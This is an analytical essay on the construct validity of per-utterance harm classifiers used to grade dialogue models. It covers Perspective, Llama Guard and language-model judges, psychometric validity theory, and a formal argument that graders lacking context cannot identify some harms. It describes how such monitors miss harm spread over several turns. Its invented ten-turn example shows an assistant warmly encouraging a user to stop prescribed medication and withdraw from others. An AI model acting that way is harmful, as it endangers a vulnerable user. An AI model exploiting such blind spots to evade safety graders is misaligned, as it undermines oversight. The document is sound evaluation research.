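# Construct validity of harm classifiers that grade dialogue models one utterance at a time

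## How harm classifiers grade dialogue models, and what makes a measure valid

A dialogue model is a language model that converses with a user, such as a chat assistant. Developers test these models for harmful replies before releasing them, and outside researchers and government institutes also test them. A test can produce many thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so evaluators leave most of the judging to a grader, an automatic system that labels model output as harmful or not. Some graders are classifiers trained on human-labelled text, and others are general-purpose language models given a written rubric. Many graders are per-utterance classifiers, which score a single message, or a user message and its reply, without any of the earlier conversation as input.

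Whether such scores measure harmfulness is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing. A construct is a property that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. Harmfulness is a construct because people cannot observe it directly in a reply, as they can the number of words. They have to judge it from the text and from what they know about the person who will act on it.

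### From a reply to a safety figure

A conversation is a sequence u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, where each u is a user message and each a is the model's reply. To grade the reply aₜ, the evaluator chooses an input window w, the part of the conversation that the grader receives. It may be aₜ alone, the exchange (uₜ, aₜ), or everything from u₁ up to aₜ. The grader computes a score s = f(w), usually between 0 and 1, and the evaluator flags the reply if s ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold. The safety figure is the number of flags divided by the number of replies, N. If 30 replies out of 1,000 reach the threshold, the evaluator reports that the model gave harmful replies 3 per cent of the time. That statement leaves out the window, the score and the threshold, any of which could have been different.

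*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) describes how Meta turned a small language model into a grader. The model's input has four parts: an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, a list of harm categories with guidelines, the conversation, and the required output format. The output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", the violated categories follow. The score is the probability that the model assigns to that first word. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant says to go to the zoo and steal one. The model grades the question as safe and the reply as unsafe, under the category of criminal planning.

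Perspective API, a free service from the Google unit Jigsaw, scores online comments for attributes such as toxicity. According to developer documentation reproduced by ModsysML, a third-party software project, between three and ten raters tag each training comment, and the label is the proportion who found the attribute in it. If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, its label is 0.6. A toxicity score of 0.9 is thus a prediction that nine in ten readers would call the comment toxic. A Llama Guard score of 0.9 is instead the probability of a word, given a set of guidelines, so comparing the two scores would mean little even though both lie between 0 and 1.

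Thresholds vary with the purpose. The same documentation recommends that social scientists studying harassment experiment with 0.7 or 0.9, and that machine-learning researchers filtering toxic text out of their data use 0.9 or 0.95. A comment with a score of 0.8 can count as toxic in one study but not in another. Tools that return a separate score for each category also need a rule for combining them. Inan and colleagues used the highest score, whether or not it came from the right category. Under that rule, if a grader labels advice on illegal weapons as hate speech, the flag still counts as correct.

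### What each kind of grader receives

Perspective grades single texts. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, described it as a web service that takes a string of text and returns a probability for each attribute, and noted that moderation systems working on whole conversations were still rare. Perspective's main customers were publishers with comment sections, who decide whether to keep or remove each comment.

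An older client reference for Perspective, Google's *Perspective Comment Analyzer API*, lists a context field that can hold the article under discussion, the comment being replied to, or a list of earlier messages. But in the documentation that ModsysML copied, the developers warned that "sending context won't change an attribute's scores". An evaluator could have sent all the earlier messages of a conversation and got the same score as for the last message alone. The developers said they scored comments separately to protect the privacy of the people who write them. Perspective goes out of service after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but published results that rely on it will stay in the literature.

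Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard because existing moderation tools did not distinguish the risk in a user's message from the risk in an assistant's reply. Its template accepts conversations of one or many turns, so an evaluator can get a score for a ten-turn conversation, but the model was fine-tuned only on single exchanges. The team took conversations that Anthropic had gathered for research on harmlessness and kept only the first human message of each. They then had a Llama model write new replies, some cooperating and some refusing, and in-house experts labelled the 13,997 resulting pairs. A random quarter of these became the test set, so the accuracy that the team measured on its own data is accuracy on opening messages and single replies. One of the two public benchmarks they added, from OpenAI, consists of 1,680 prompts.

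Meta has since released further versions, and other developers publish similar open guard models, which are also language models fine-tuned to return a safety label for text in a fixed template. For any of them, an evaluator needs to check what the template accepts, what the training and test data contained, and what the evaluation script sends. These are easy to confuse, but only the script determines the input window.

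This matters most for language-model judges, the general-purpose models that grade from a rubric. They can take a full transcript, often a very long one, but they receive only what the evaluator puts in the prompt. If a script submits replies one at a time, even the most capable judge becomes a per-utterance classifier. Evaluators may do this because short inputs cost less, or because a benchmark made of single prompts has no earlier turns to include. The name of the grader in a safety report is therefore poor evidence of how much of each conversation it received.

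### A ten-turn example

An invented conversation of ten turns, each a user message and its reply, illustrates the difference between windows. Six of the turns are described here, and the others are similar. In the first, the user says that the tablets a doctor prescribed for depression help but leave them feeling flat, and the assistant replies that it makes sense to pay attention to how one feels. In the third, the user says they skipped the tablets over the weekend and felt more alive, and the assistant is glad the weekend went well. By the fifth, the user has cancelled a dinner because the others only ask the same questions, and the assistant answers that protecting one's energy is healthy. In the seventh, the user has thrown the tablets away, and the assistant congratulates them on a real step. In the ninth, the user mutes a group chat. In the tenth, the user has turned off their phone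 and says the flat is quiet at last, and the assistant wishes them a peaceful, well-earned evening.

Only the user's first message names the tablets. After that, the user writes "them" or "the box". Taken alone, each of the model's replies is something a good-natured friend might write to someone who had changed their weekend plans. A psychiatrist who read the whole transcript would see that a patient had stopped taking a prescribed medicine and withdrawn from the people most likely to notice a relapse, and that the model had encouraged each step.

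A grader that receives only the tenth reply scores a wish for a peaceful evening. Including the tenth user message adds a mention of a phone and a quiet flat. If all ten scores fall below the threshold, the conversation counts as ten harmless replies in the safety figure.

### Counting a grader's errors

Researchers test a grader by comparing its flags with a reference judgement, which is the verdict of human annotators or experts on the same items. Suppose annotators label 1,000 replies and find 100 harmful, and the grader's flags are distributed as follows.

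| Reference judgement | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful items that the grader flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5 per cent. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it, so a developer who wants to miss less harm has to accept more false alarms. In this example the grader flags 12.5 per cent of the replies, although only 10 per cent are harmful, because the 45 false alarms outnumber the 20 misses.

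Both rates treat the reference judgement as the truth. If annotators labelled the ten replies of the example conversation one at a time, they would probably call all ten harmless, and a grader that passed them all would have made no mistakes. If the annotators had the transcript, they may well mark several of the later replies as harmful, and the same grader scores would then contain several misses. Annotators also disagree with each other. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a study of how internet users judge online comments, attributes such disagreement to people's lived experience, cultural perspective, views on free speech and access to the appropriate context.

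### Reliability and validity

Social scientists distinguish between a measure's reliability and its validity. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) sets out that distinction for computer scientists, who had mostly judged their models by how well they predict new data. A measure is reliable if similar inputs, perhaps at different times, yield similar outputs. It is valid if its outputs are meaningful and useful as measurements of what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach liken reliability to precision in statistics and validity to the absence of bias.

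They explain measurement error using a person's height. Repeated measurements of a height h give readings ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where εₙ is the error of the nth reading. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. If the person keeps their shoes on, every reading becomes h + b + εₙ, where b is the height of the heels. The mean then approaches h + b, and taking more readings doesn't remove b.

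Much of what evaluators usually do to improve a measurement reduces ε. A classifier with fixed weights returns almost the same score for the same text every time, at least until a hosted service's provider changes the model. Judges that generate their verdicts by random sampling vary more, but averaging several verdicts reduces the variation. A larger set of test prompts narrows the margin of error for the share of utterances flagged. None of these steps changes b, which for a per-utterance classifier includes any difference the missing turns would have made to the score.

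Unreliability tends to show up as inconsistent scores. Jacobs and Wallach recount how a statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A score that consistently measures the wrong thing shows no such inconsistency. In their example from American healthcare, software selected patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. Black patients had cost less than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, and they made up only 18 per cent of the patients one such model selected. Such a model can predict costs accurately and still be wrong about needs, and checking its cost predictions would not reveal the problem.

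### Construct validity in psychological testing

Psychologists faced the problem of doubtful reference judgements in the 1950s. At the time, they usually validated a test by correlating it with a criterion. For example, an employer gives applicants a test with wooden blocks, later measures how well they do the job, and computes the correlation. The employer doesn't need to know what the test measures as long as it predicts job performance. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that this procedure is not enough when no available criterion is fully adequate, and that the investigator then has to study what accounts for the scores.

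Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating. If somebody offers it as evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, however, there are other possible explanations, such as that the test measures academic ambition. Further findings can help decide between them. Suppose the test also correlates .68 with an existing anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Theories of anxiety predict the high correlations, and the negligible ones count against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that relates a construct to observations and to other constructs. Anyone who claims that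 a test measures a construct has to state enough of this network for others to derive predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

They were just as strict about the criterion. Suppose a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid, and the deciding observation was that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test that counts the dots in a drawing may be just as good, or as poor, a sample of rigidity. A report comparing the test with the psychiatrist's rating should therefore state how extensive the psychiatrist's contact with the patient was, so that readers can judge the criterion. For a grader of dialogue, the corresponding fact is how much of each conversation the annotators read.

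Cronbach and Meehl also wanted to report a test's degree of validity instead of just calling it "valid", and showed how one might set bounds on it. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent (.40²) of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity is 36 per cent (.60²), so the true share is between 36 and 84 per cent. The same calculation would work for a grader whose scores correlate with something that isn't part of harm, such as the length of the reply.

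Forty years later, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick combined the various kinds of validity into one. He held that validity is a property of what test scores mean and of the actions people base on them, not of the test itself. The same grader can therefore support one claim but not another. If it flags few of a model's utterances, that may be good evidence that the model seldom uses slurs, but weak evidence that the model is safe to talk to for someone who is thinking of stopping treatment.

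Messick named two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when it is too broad, so that scores also depend on things outside the construct. For example, a history test may be so hard to read that poor readers fail it even if they know the history. Harm classifiers are vulnerable to both threats. Grading one reply at a time leaves out any harm that depends on earlier turns. Perspective's toxicity scores show irrelevant variance. Its developers acknowledge, in documentation that ModsysML reproduces, that comments with words such as "gay" or "muslim" sometimes get higher scores because abusive comments in the training data mention those groups so often.

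Messick conceded that the boundaries of a construct are open to dispute. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, for example, but the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics counts it as part of "mathematical power". The warmth of the replies in the ten-turn conversation is a similar case. It could be treated as a matter of manner, which a harm score should ignore, but if it leads the user from one step to the next, a grader that ignores it underrepresents the harm. The scores cannot settle this, so someone has to define what harmfulness includes and defend that definition.

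Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that validity theory had made a simple concept too complicated. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. *Validity and Truth*, by the same three psychologists, gives a shorter definition, that a test is valid for an attribute if and only if it is true that its scores measure that attribute. On this account, correlations with measures of other attributes are irrelevant to validity, and validation research should examine how the attribute affects the score.

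This view sets two requirements that are hard for harm graders to meet. First, harmfulness has to exist as an attribute of replies or conversations, and it is far from obvious that slurs, instructions for making weapons and encouragement to stop taking a medicine share one such attribute. Second, that attribute must affect the score, which it can do only through the grader's input window. If the tenth reply is harmful because of what happened in turns one to nine, those turns cannot affect the score when the grader receives only the tenth reply.

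A follower of Messick can answer that developers have to decide whether to release a model before philosophers agree on what harm is, and that several kinds of evidence together can support a modest claim in the meantime. This seems the more workable position for a property as contested as harmfulness, and it allows validity to come in degrees. The causal question is still worth asking, because it can reveal a failure that correlations hide. If every harmful conversation in a test set also ended on an openly harmful reply, scores for the last reply would agree closely with experts' verdicts on whole conversations, and this would look like strong evidence of validity. The agreement would disappear on conversations like the ten-turn example, because the earlier turns never affect the score.

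### Four levels between a concept and a number

The theory reached AI evaluation largely through Jacobs and Wallach and their later collaborators. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) adapted a four-level scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier had published in 2001. The first level, the background concept, is the full range of meanings people attach to a term. The systematized concept is the specific formulation a researcher chooses, usually with an explicit definition. The instrument is the procedure that produces the measurements, such as a classifier or a set of annotation guidelines. The measurements are the labels or scores for individual cases.

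Wallach and colleagues use demeaning text as an example. The background concept covers everything anyone might mean by the phrase. A researcher could systematize it as a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a social group with an animal or a disease. A classifier trained to detect each pattern is the instrument, and its yes-or-no labels on a system's outputs are the measurements. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, relied on crowdworkers without an explicit systematized concept, so the workers had to use their own, possibly contradictory, ideas of what a stereotype is.

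The original Llama Guard does better on such an inspection. Inan and colleagues wrote down a systematized concept: six categories, ranging from violence and hate to criminal planning, each with a description of what counts as a violation. They presented it as a sample taxonomy, not a comprehensive one. None of the six categories mentions medical advice or isolation from other people, which leaves gaps when the taxonomy is applied to the ten-turn conversation. The nearest category is suicide and self-harm, which covers statements that encourage people to harm themselves, but whether it includes approval for skipping tablets is open to argument. That category is also the smallest in the training data, with 89 of the 13,997 prompts. A grader of this design might therefore pass the conversation even with the full transcript in its window, because the systematized concept doesn't clearly cover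 the harm in it.

Separating the levels also separates conceptual disputes from operational ones. Doctors, patients and regulators don't need to know anything about classifiers to have a say in whether encouraging someone to stop taking a medicine should count as harm, which is a conceptual question. Data are needed to settle the operational question of whether a given grader detects such encouragement. For operational questions, Wallach and colleagues recommend the established forms of validity evidence, including content validity (whether the instrument captures all relevant aspects of the systematized concept) and convergent validity (whether its results resemble those of other validated instruments).

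Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with poorly validated measures gives "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest. It would probably correlate well with other scores based on arrests, but that correlation would hide the difference between arrests and crimes. Agreement between two graders has the same weakness if both receive only single replies.

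The four levels describe how to define a concept and apply the definition, but they don't specify what a single case is, so they leave the input window open. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, filled this gap by describing every measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. The amount, concept, instances and population each need their own definition and procedure. They note that whether an instance is labeled "stereotyping" may depend on whether it is represented as an output alone or as an output with its input. The population matters as much. A team that wants to know how common stereotyping is in typical use will vastly overestimate it if the instances come from people who are trying to provoke it.

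Two evaluators can agree on what harm is and use the same grader at the same threshold, yet still measure different things, because one reports the share of replies that are harmful and the other reports the share of conversations. Under the first measure, a ten-turn conversation adds ten cases to the denominator and possibly none to the numerator. Under the second, the same conversation is a single case that may well count as harmful.

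## Whether harm belongs to an utterance, an exchange or a conversation

Counting harmful replies assumes that each reply is harmful or harmless on its own, whereas counting harmful conversations does not. Harm could belong to the utterance, the exchange or the conversation. If it belongs to the utterance, the text of the reply aₜ settles whether the reply is harmful. If it belongs to the exchange, the answer depends on both the user's message uₜ and the reply aₜ, so the same reply can be harmful after one message and harmless after another. If it belongs to the conversation, the answer depends on the whole sequence u₁, a₁, …, uₜ, aₜ, including its order.

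Some harms may belong to a single utterance and others to an exchange or a whole conversation, so it makes sense to ask of each harm how much of the dialogue is needed to judge it. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) separated utterance-level unsafety from context-sensitive unsafety. The first covers language that they consider unsafe in any context, such as a statement that the speaker wants to punch women in the face. The second covers replies that seem safe alone but become unsafe given the message before them. To build a dataset of context-sensitive cases, they kept only replies that annotators judged safe when read alone. Annotators or classifiers then labelled each of these replies together with its preceding message, which produced 5,181 unsafe pairs and 6,311 safe ones.

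### Four hard cases

Whether a reply is harmful can depend on the message it answers. Sun and colleagues give the example of "I think so", which is harmless alone but harmful as an answer to the claim that all members of a race are violent. McGowan (2022), in *Beyond Speech Acts*, explains this kind of dependence with the philosopher David Lewis's idea of a conversational score, a running record of everything that matters for assessing and continuing a conversation. Suppose two neighbours are discussing one neighbour's dog, and the other brings up their own dog, Braun. From then on, "the dog" means Braun. McGowan holds that every contribution changes the record in this way, and so changes what people may properly say next, whether or not the speaker intends it. On this view, agreeing with a slur would also make a second slur more acceptable. Agreement may instead only express a view about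 what is acceptable, without changing it. Either way, a grader needs the earlier message to know what the reply agrees with.

For *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers label each comment in 2,000 Reddit threads as offensive or not and record whether it agreed with each earlier comment. Of the human replies that agreed with an offensive comment, 90.7 per cent were also labelled offensive. This suggests that readers of a whole thread seldom consider such agreement inoffensive, but the figure doesn't isolate the effect of agreeing, because some of those replies would have been offensive anyway.

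Suppose a model replies, "Two 500 mg tablets every four to six hours, and no more than eight in a day." This is ordinary advice for a healthy adult who asks about paracetamol for a headache, but it describes a dangerous overdose if a parent asks what to give a feverish three-year-old. The exchange reveals the danger to the child because the parent mentions the child, but it would not reveal the danger to an adult with severe liver disease who asked the healthy adult's question without mentioning the illness. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) formally defines a response as user-specifically unsafe if it is safe for the general population but creates risks for a particular group of users.

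Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, describe a closely analogous case in which a user receives fitness advice that includes a moderate calorie deficit. The advice suits a 27-year-old runner but is risky for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. The team collected three models' replies to health and finance questions and had a language-model judge rate each reply's safety from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a user profile. The same replies averaged about 5 without a profile and about 3 when the profile described a highly vulnerable user.

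The third case is a refusal that quotes an insult. A user asks for a post calling an ethnic group greedy by nature, and the model declines, repeats the phrase and explains that it comes from a medieval stereotype. The reply mentions the insult without using it to insult anyone. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on people's written responses to hateful posts, many of which repeat part of the post. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20 per cent of these responses as hateful, and GPT-4 flagged 9 per cent. Across responses to hate and to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of those in which it had failed to recognise that the offending words were being mentioned, compared with 4.5 per cent of those in which it had recognised this.

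The refusal about greed contains everything a grader needs, so a false alarm there is a mistake in reading, not a fault of the input window. Some quotations can't be identified from the utterance alone. Gligorić and colleagues point out that people writing informally often leave out quotation marks. One response in their data asks what the other person means by a phrase, and only the post it answers shows whose phrase it is.

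The fourth case, the ten-turn conversation about the tablets, can't be judged from any single exchange, because only the user's first message names the tablets. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls harms of this kind compositional, meaning that each response may appear benign in isolation while the cumulative effect is not. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues), a viewpoint article mostly by psychiatrists and other clinicians, argues that a user's mental health can deteriorate without any overtly unsafe text from the chatbot. The signs it lists include disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people.

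Adding up the scores of smaller units could plausibly capture the harm of a conversation made up of ten small harms, each too slight to reach the threshold, but only if the grader measures each one in context. Praise for throwing something away adds no harm if the thing is old newspapers, but a good deal if it is medicine. Scoring each exchange separately would miss that difference, however sensitive the grader.

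Harm that appears late in a conversation differs from harm that depends on the whole of it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable model behaviour, mainly scores replies to opening messages, but it includes 229 conversations whose first violation comes at a later turn. If a model claims to be sentient in its fifth reply, a per-utterance classifier may well catch it, provided the evaluator submits that reply. Submitting every reply separately would not expose the harm in the tablets conversation.

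### Errors in both directions

Missing context can hide harm, but it can also make a judge too strict. In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, replies to financial questions averaged between 4.6 and 5.0 when the judge had no user profile, but between 5.4 and 5.8 when it had profiles of users with low vulnerability. Without a profile, the judge was slightly too strict for these users and too lenient for another group. The team did not check its judge against human experts and warns that the exact numbers depend on the prompt and the rating scale, so the direction of these differences is more reliable than their size.

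Earlier turns can also make a reply less harmful. A sentence that would be a threat in the model's own voice is harmless if the user has asked the model to translate a threatening letter to show the police. Even Sun and colleagues' example of utterance-level unsafety could appear in an acceptable reply as a villain's dialogue. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a study of the companion app Replika, makes a similar point about emotional validation, which can be supportive in a benign situation and harmful in a high-risk one. A grader that ignores context would mark good replies as harmful if it penalised all validation, and would pass the replies in the tablets conversation if it approved all validation.

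Some rubrics already allow harm to belong to either an utterance or a conversation. The scale in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) gives a reply −3 if it is extremely harmful in itself, and −2 if it contains no harmful vocabulary but conveys harmful content within the full conversation. A reply that corrects dangerous advice from an earlier turn counts as harmless, so context can count for or against a reply. The scale also ranks harm in the text itself as worse than harm that depends on context. This is hard to justify in general, because the paracetamol reply contains no harmful vocabulary but could kill a child.

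### Why no scoring rule can recover a lost distinction

*Mental Health AI Safety Claims Must Preserve Temporal Evidence* (Dutta and Kandala, 2026) presents the problem as a short formal argument. Let C be the set of possible interactions. Each interaction c is an ordered sequence that includes what the user and the system do, the history available at each turn, and risk-relevant states of the user such as distress, whether or not anyone observes them. Let S(c) be the safety status of c, for example harmful or harmless. An evaluation protocol has access to c only through a compression function φ: C → Z, which maps each interaction to the representation that the protocol keeps, such as the last reply, an average rating or a count of events. The evaluator then applies a scoring rule g to φ(c), so the verdict is g(φ(c)).

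*Definition.* A protocol exhibits temporal safety non-identifiability for S if C contains interactions c and c′ with φ(c) = φ(c′) but S(c) ≠ S(c′).

*Proposition.* If such a pair exists, no deterministic evaluator that depends only on φ(c) determines S correctly for every interaction in C, and no randomised evaluator whose output distribution depends only on φ(c) can guarantee a correct verdict on both members of the pair.

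*Proof.* Since φ(c) = φ(c′), a deterministic rule g returns the same verdict for both interactions, g(φ(c)) = g(φ(c′)). The correct verdicts differ, so at least one returned verdict is wrong. A randomised rule has the same distribution of verdicts for both interactions, so if it were certain to give the correct verdict on c, it would be certain to give the wrong one on c′.

Dutta and Kandala wrote about mental health and about harms that unfold over time, but the proof doesn't use either. It works for any lost information, including a single preceding message. Let r be the paracetamol reply, c the parent's exchange and c′ the healthy adult's:

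- c = (question about a three-year-old, r), and S(c) = harmful
- c′ = (question about an adult's headache, r), and S(c′) = harmless

A per-utterance classifier that receives only the reply has φ(c) = φ(c′) = r. If g(r) reaches the threshold τ, the grader flags both exchanges, including the adult's, which is a false alarm. If g(r) is below τ, it passes both and misses the parent's. A randomised grader that flags r with probability p is right about the parent's exchange with probability p and about the adult's with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy over the pair is 50 per cent whatever p is. Separating the two exchanges requires a change to φ, because a grader with a stronger model, a better rubric or a different threshold would still treat them identically.

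Dutta and Kandala state the general condition that a protocol can identify a safety property only if the property is constant within each equivalence class, meaning each group of interactions with the same representation. A grader that receives only the reply "I agree" could therefore identify how harmful it is only if it were equally harmful whatever came before it.

### The premises and the objections to them

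To get from the proposition to a criticism of an actual evaluation takes three premises:

1. The grader's verdict depends only on its input window.
2. Some conversations match inside that window but differ in whether they are harmful.
3. The evaluator presents the scores as evidence about harm in the sense in which those conversations differ.

If the evaluator's verdicts are taken to be about harm in that sense, they are therefore wrong for at least one conversation in every such pair. The premise about the window is true by construction. An evaluator can tell the grader that all the users are teenagers, for example, but this distinguishes two conversations only if it is true of only one of them.

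Someone could deny that such pairs exist by defining harmfulness as a property of the text alone. A reply would then have the same status in every conversation, and the proposition would not apply. This definition is consistent, but it gives the paracetamol reply the same label whether it concerns a toddler or an adult. A developer might find such a measure useful, perhaps for filtering offensive wording, but few people would call what it measures harmfulness.

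A more practical objection is that the pairs may be rare. The proposition requires only one pair, so it is no help in estimating how many there are. A standard result about classification shows what the frequency depends on. For each possible content z of the window, let P(z) be the probability that it occurs and q(z) the share of its occurrences that are harmful. The best possible grader flags z when q(z) is above one half, so its error rate on z is the smaller of q(z) and 1 − q(z). Its overall error rate is

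Σ P(z) · min(q(z), 1 − q(z)), summed over all z.

Any pair that occurs in practice makes this sum greater than zero, but the sum may still be tiny. Suppose a model gives the paracetamol reply 1,000 times, 20 times to parents of small children and 980 times to healthy adults. The most accurate grader that receives only the reply passes all 1,000 and is right 98 per cent of the time. It also misses all 20 dangerous cases, so its true positive rate for this reply is zero. The objection therefore holds for overall accuracy, but it is much weaker when the purpose of the evaluation is to find the rare cases.

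There is evidence that changing the context can change whether people judge a query safe, for many kinds of request though not all. CASE-Bench, a dataset described in *Useless but Safe?* (2026), pairs each of 450 queries from 45 categories with one safe and one unsafe context, and 21 annotators judged each combination. The team that reused the dataset dropped four categories. Annotators labelled every query about child-related crimes unsafe in either context, and their judgements did not shift significantly for the other three categories, which included evasion of law enforcement. Since the contexts were chosen to be safe or unsafe, the dataset cannot show how often context matters in ordinary use. Dutta and Kandala call their result "deliberately modest", and in their trial on counselling transcripts, a per-turn score identified poor sessions better than a measure of change over time.

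The reply may also reflect its context. A reply to the parent might mention the child, and the two windows would then no longer match. Sun and colleagues' data offer some support for this. Their classifier's overall F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was 84.0 per cent with the preceding message and 70.6 per cent without it. Without context it did almost as well on unauthorised medical advice (90.9 against 94.5 per cent) but much worse on replies that offend the user (63.0 against 85.2). Words about medicines and treatments make medical advice recognisable without context. Some of the unsafe medical replies also came from a collection of medical consultations, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise a reply's source.

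Research on reconstructing prompts from replies bears on the same question. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) reported in *GPT, But Backwards* that no existing method could reliably recover a model's input from its output text alone. *PTP* (2026) describes a model trained to generate text in reverse, from reply to prompt. This model reconstructs prompts better than earlier methods, but it can also produce several different prompts for one reply, all of which lead the original model to similar replies. A grader that sees only the reply is left uncertain when one of those prompts would make the reply harmful and another would not.

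Replies contain the fewest clues about the preceding conversation in the cases where evaluators most need them. When a parent asks what dose of a medicine to give a child, a model that takes the child into account gives a child's dose or refers the parent to a pharmacist, so its reply shows that the question was about a child. A model that ignores the child gives the standard adult answer, and a classifier that sees only this reply cannot distinguish it from an appropriate answer to an adult. Short replies such as "I agree" also contain few clues.

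Finally, the evaluator may claim only local safety, meaning that the replies are acceptable as isolated pieces of text. Dutta and Kandala accept such claims and propose a reporting standard, SCOPE, to keep claims within the evidence. An evaluator who reports how often replies contain abusive language is making a local claim. The proposition is an objection only if the evaluator presents that figure as the model's rate of harm.

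### Three kinds of missing information

Information can be missing from a grader's input in three ways, and they need different remedies.

| What is missing | Two cases that look the same to a grader without it | Smallest window that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The preceding message | "I agree" after a slur, and after a remark about the weather | The exchange |
| The order and accumulation of turns | A quiet evening after stopping treatment, and after an exam | The conversation |
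| Facts about the user | The paracetamol reply to a healthy adult, and to one with undisclosed liver disease | None |

The preceding message is the easiest context to supply, since the evaluation script can submit the whole exchange instead of only the reply. Sun and colleagues' dataset covers only this kind of context, pairing each reply with a single earlier message.

Harm that depends on the order or accumulation of turns cannot be judged from a single exchange. A student might talk about revision for nine turns, finish the last exam and then write that the phone is off and the flat is quiet at last, and the assistant might wish the student a peaceful, well-earned evening. This final exchange can match the one in the tablets conversation word for word, so a grader that receives only the exchange must give both the same score. A protocol that collects every turn still loses their order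 if it reduces them to totals. Dutta and Kandala describe two systems with the same final symptom score, the same average rating and the same number of references to crisis services. One refers the user at the first credible sign of danger, and the other does so only after several turns of delay and reinforcement.

Even a complete transcript may leave out facts about the user. Dutta and Kandala's definition covers this case because their interactions include unobserved states of the user, which makes the transcript itself a compression function. Morrin and colleagues make the clinical point that users in very different mental states can write in similar language, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least.

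Users could disclose more about themselves, but this helps only partly. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new replies. With these facts added, the safety score for highly vulnerable users from a judge who saw the full profile rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile. Judging replies against invented profiles, as that study did, shows only how a reply would suit a person of a given description. Morrin and colleagues propose measuring a conversation's effect on actual users by asking them afterwards how certain they feel and whether they would still consider evidence against their beliefs, and by tracking their sleep that night.

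## How often context changes human judgements of harm

The formal argument shows that missing context can make a verdict wrong, but not how often it does. To study this, researchers have had people label messages with and without the earlier conversation and compared the labels. Most of these experiments used online comments between people, so they measure how much context changes human judgements, not how often dialogue models cause harm.

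### The Wikipedia experiment

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, ran the founding experiment. They drew 250 comments at random from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. One group of crowdworkers read each comment alone. Another group also read the discussion's title and the comment being answered, called the parent. No worker belonged to both groups, so nobody judging a comment alone could remember its parent. Three workers in each group judged every comment, and the team averaged and rounded each group's judgements into a single label, toxic or not. They defined a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make a reader leave the discussion. For example, "Great argument!" is hard to judge by that definition without knowing that the parent called somebody "inherently stupid".

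The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2 per cent. The first group, which judged the comments without context, labelled 11 toxic, and the second, which saw the context, labelled 16 toxic. Both groups labelled seven of the same comments toxic, while nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it.

| | Toxic with context | Not toxic with context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
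| Toxic without context | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Not toxic without context | 9 | 230 | 239 |
| Total | 16 | 234 | 250 |

The labels given with and without context agree on 237 of the 250 comments, or 94.8 per cent. If the labels given with context are the reference judgement, only 7 of the 16 toxic comments were also labelled toxic without it, a true positive rate of 44 per cent. As in the paracetamol example, agreement is high mainly because harm is rare. Labelling every comment harmless would have produced 93.6 per cent agreement.

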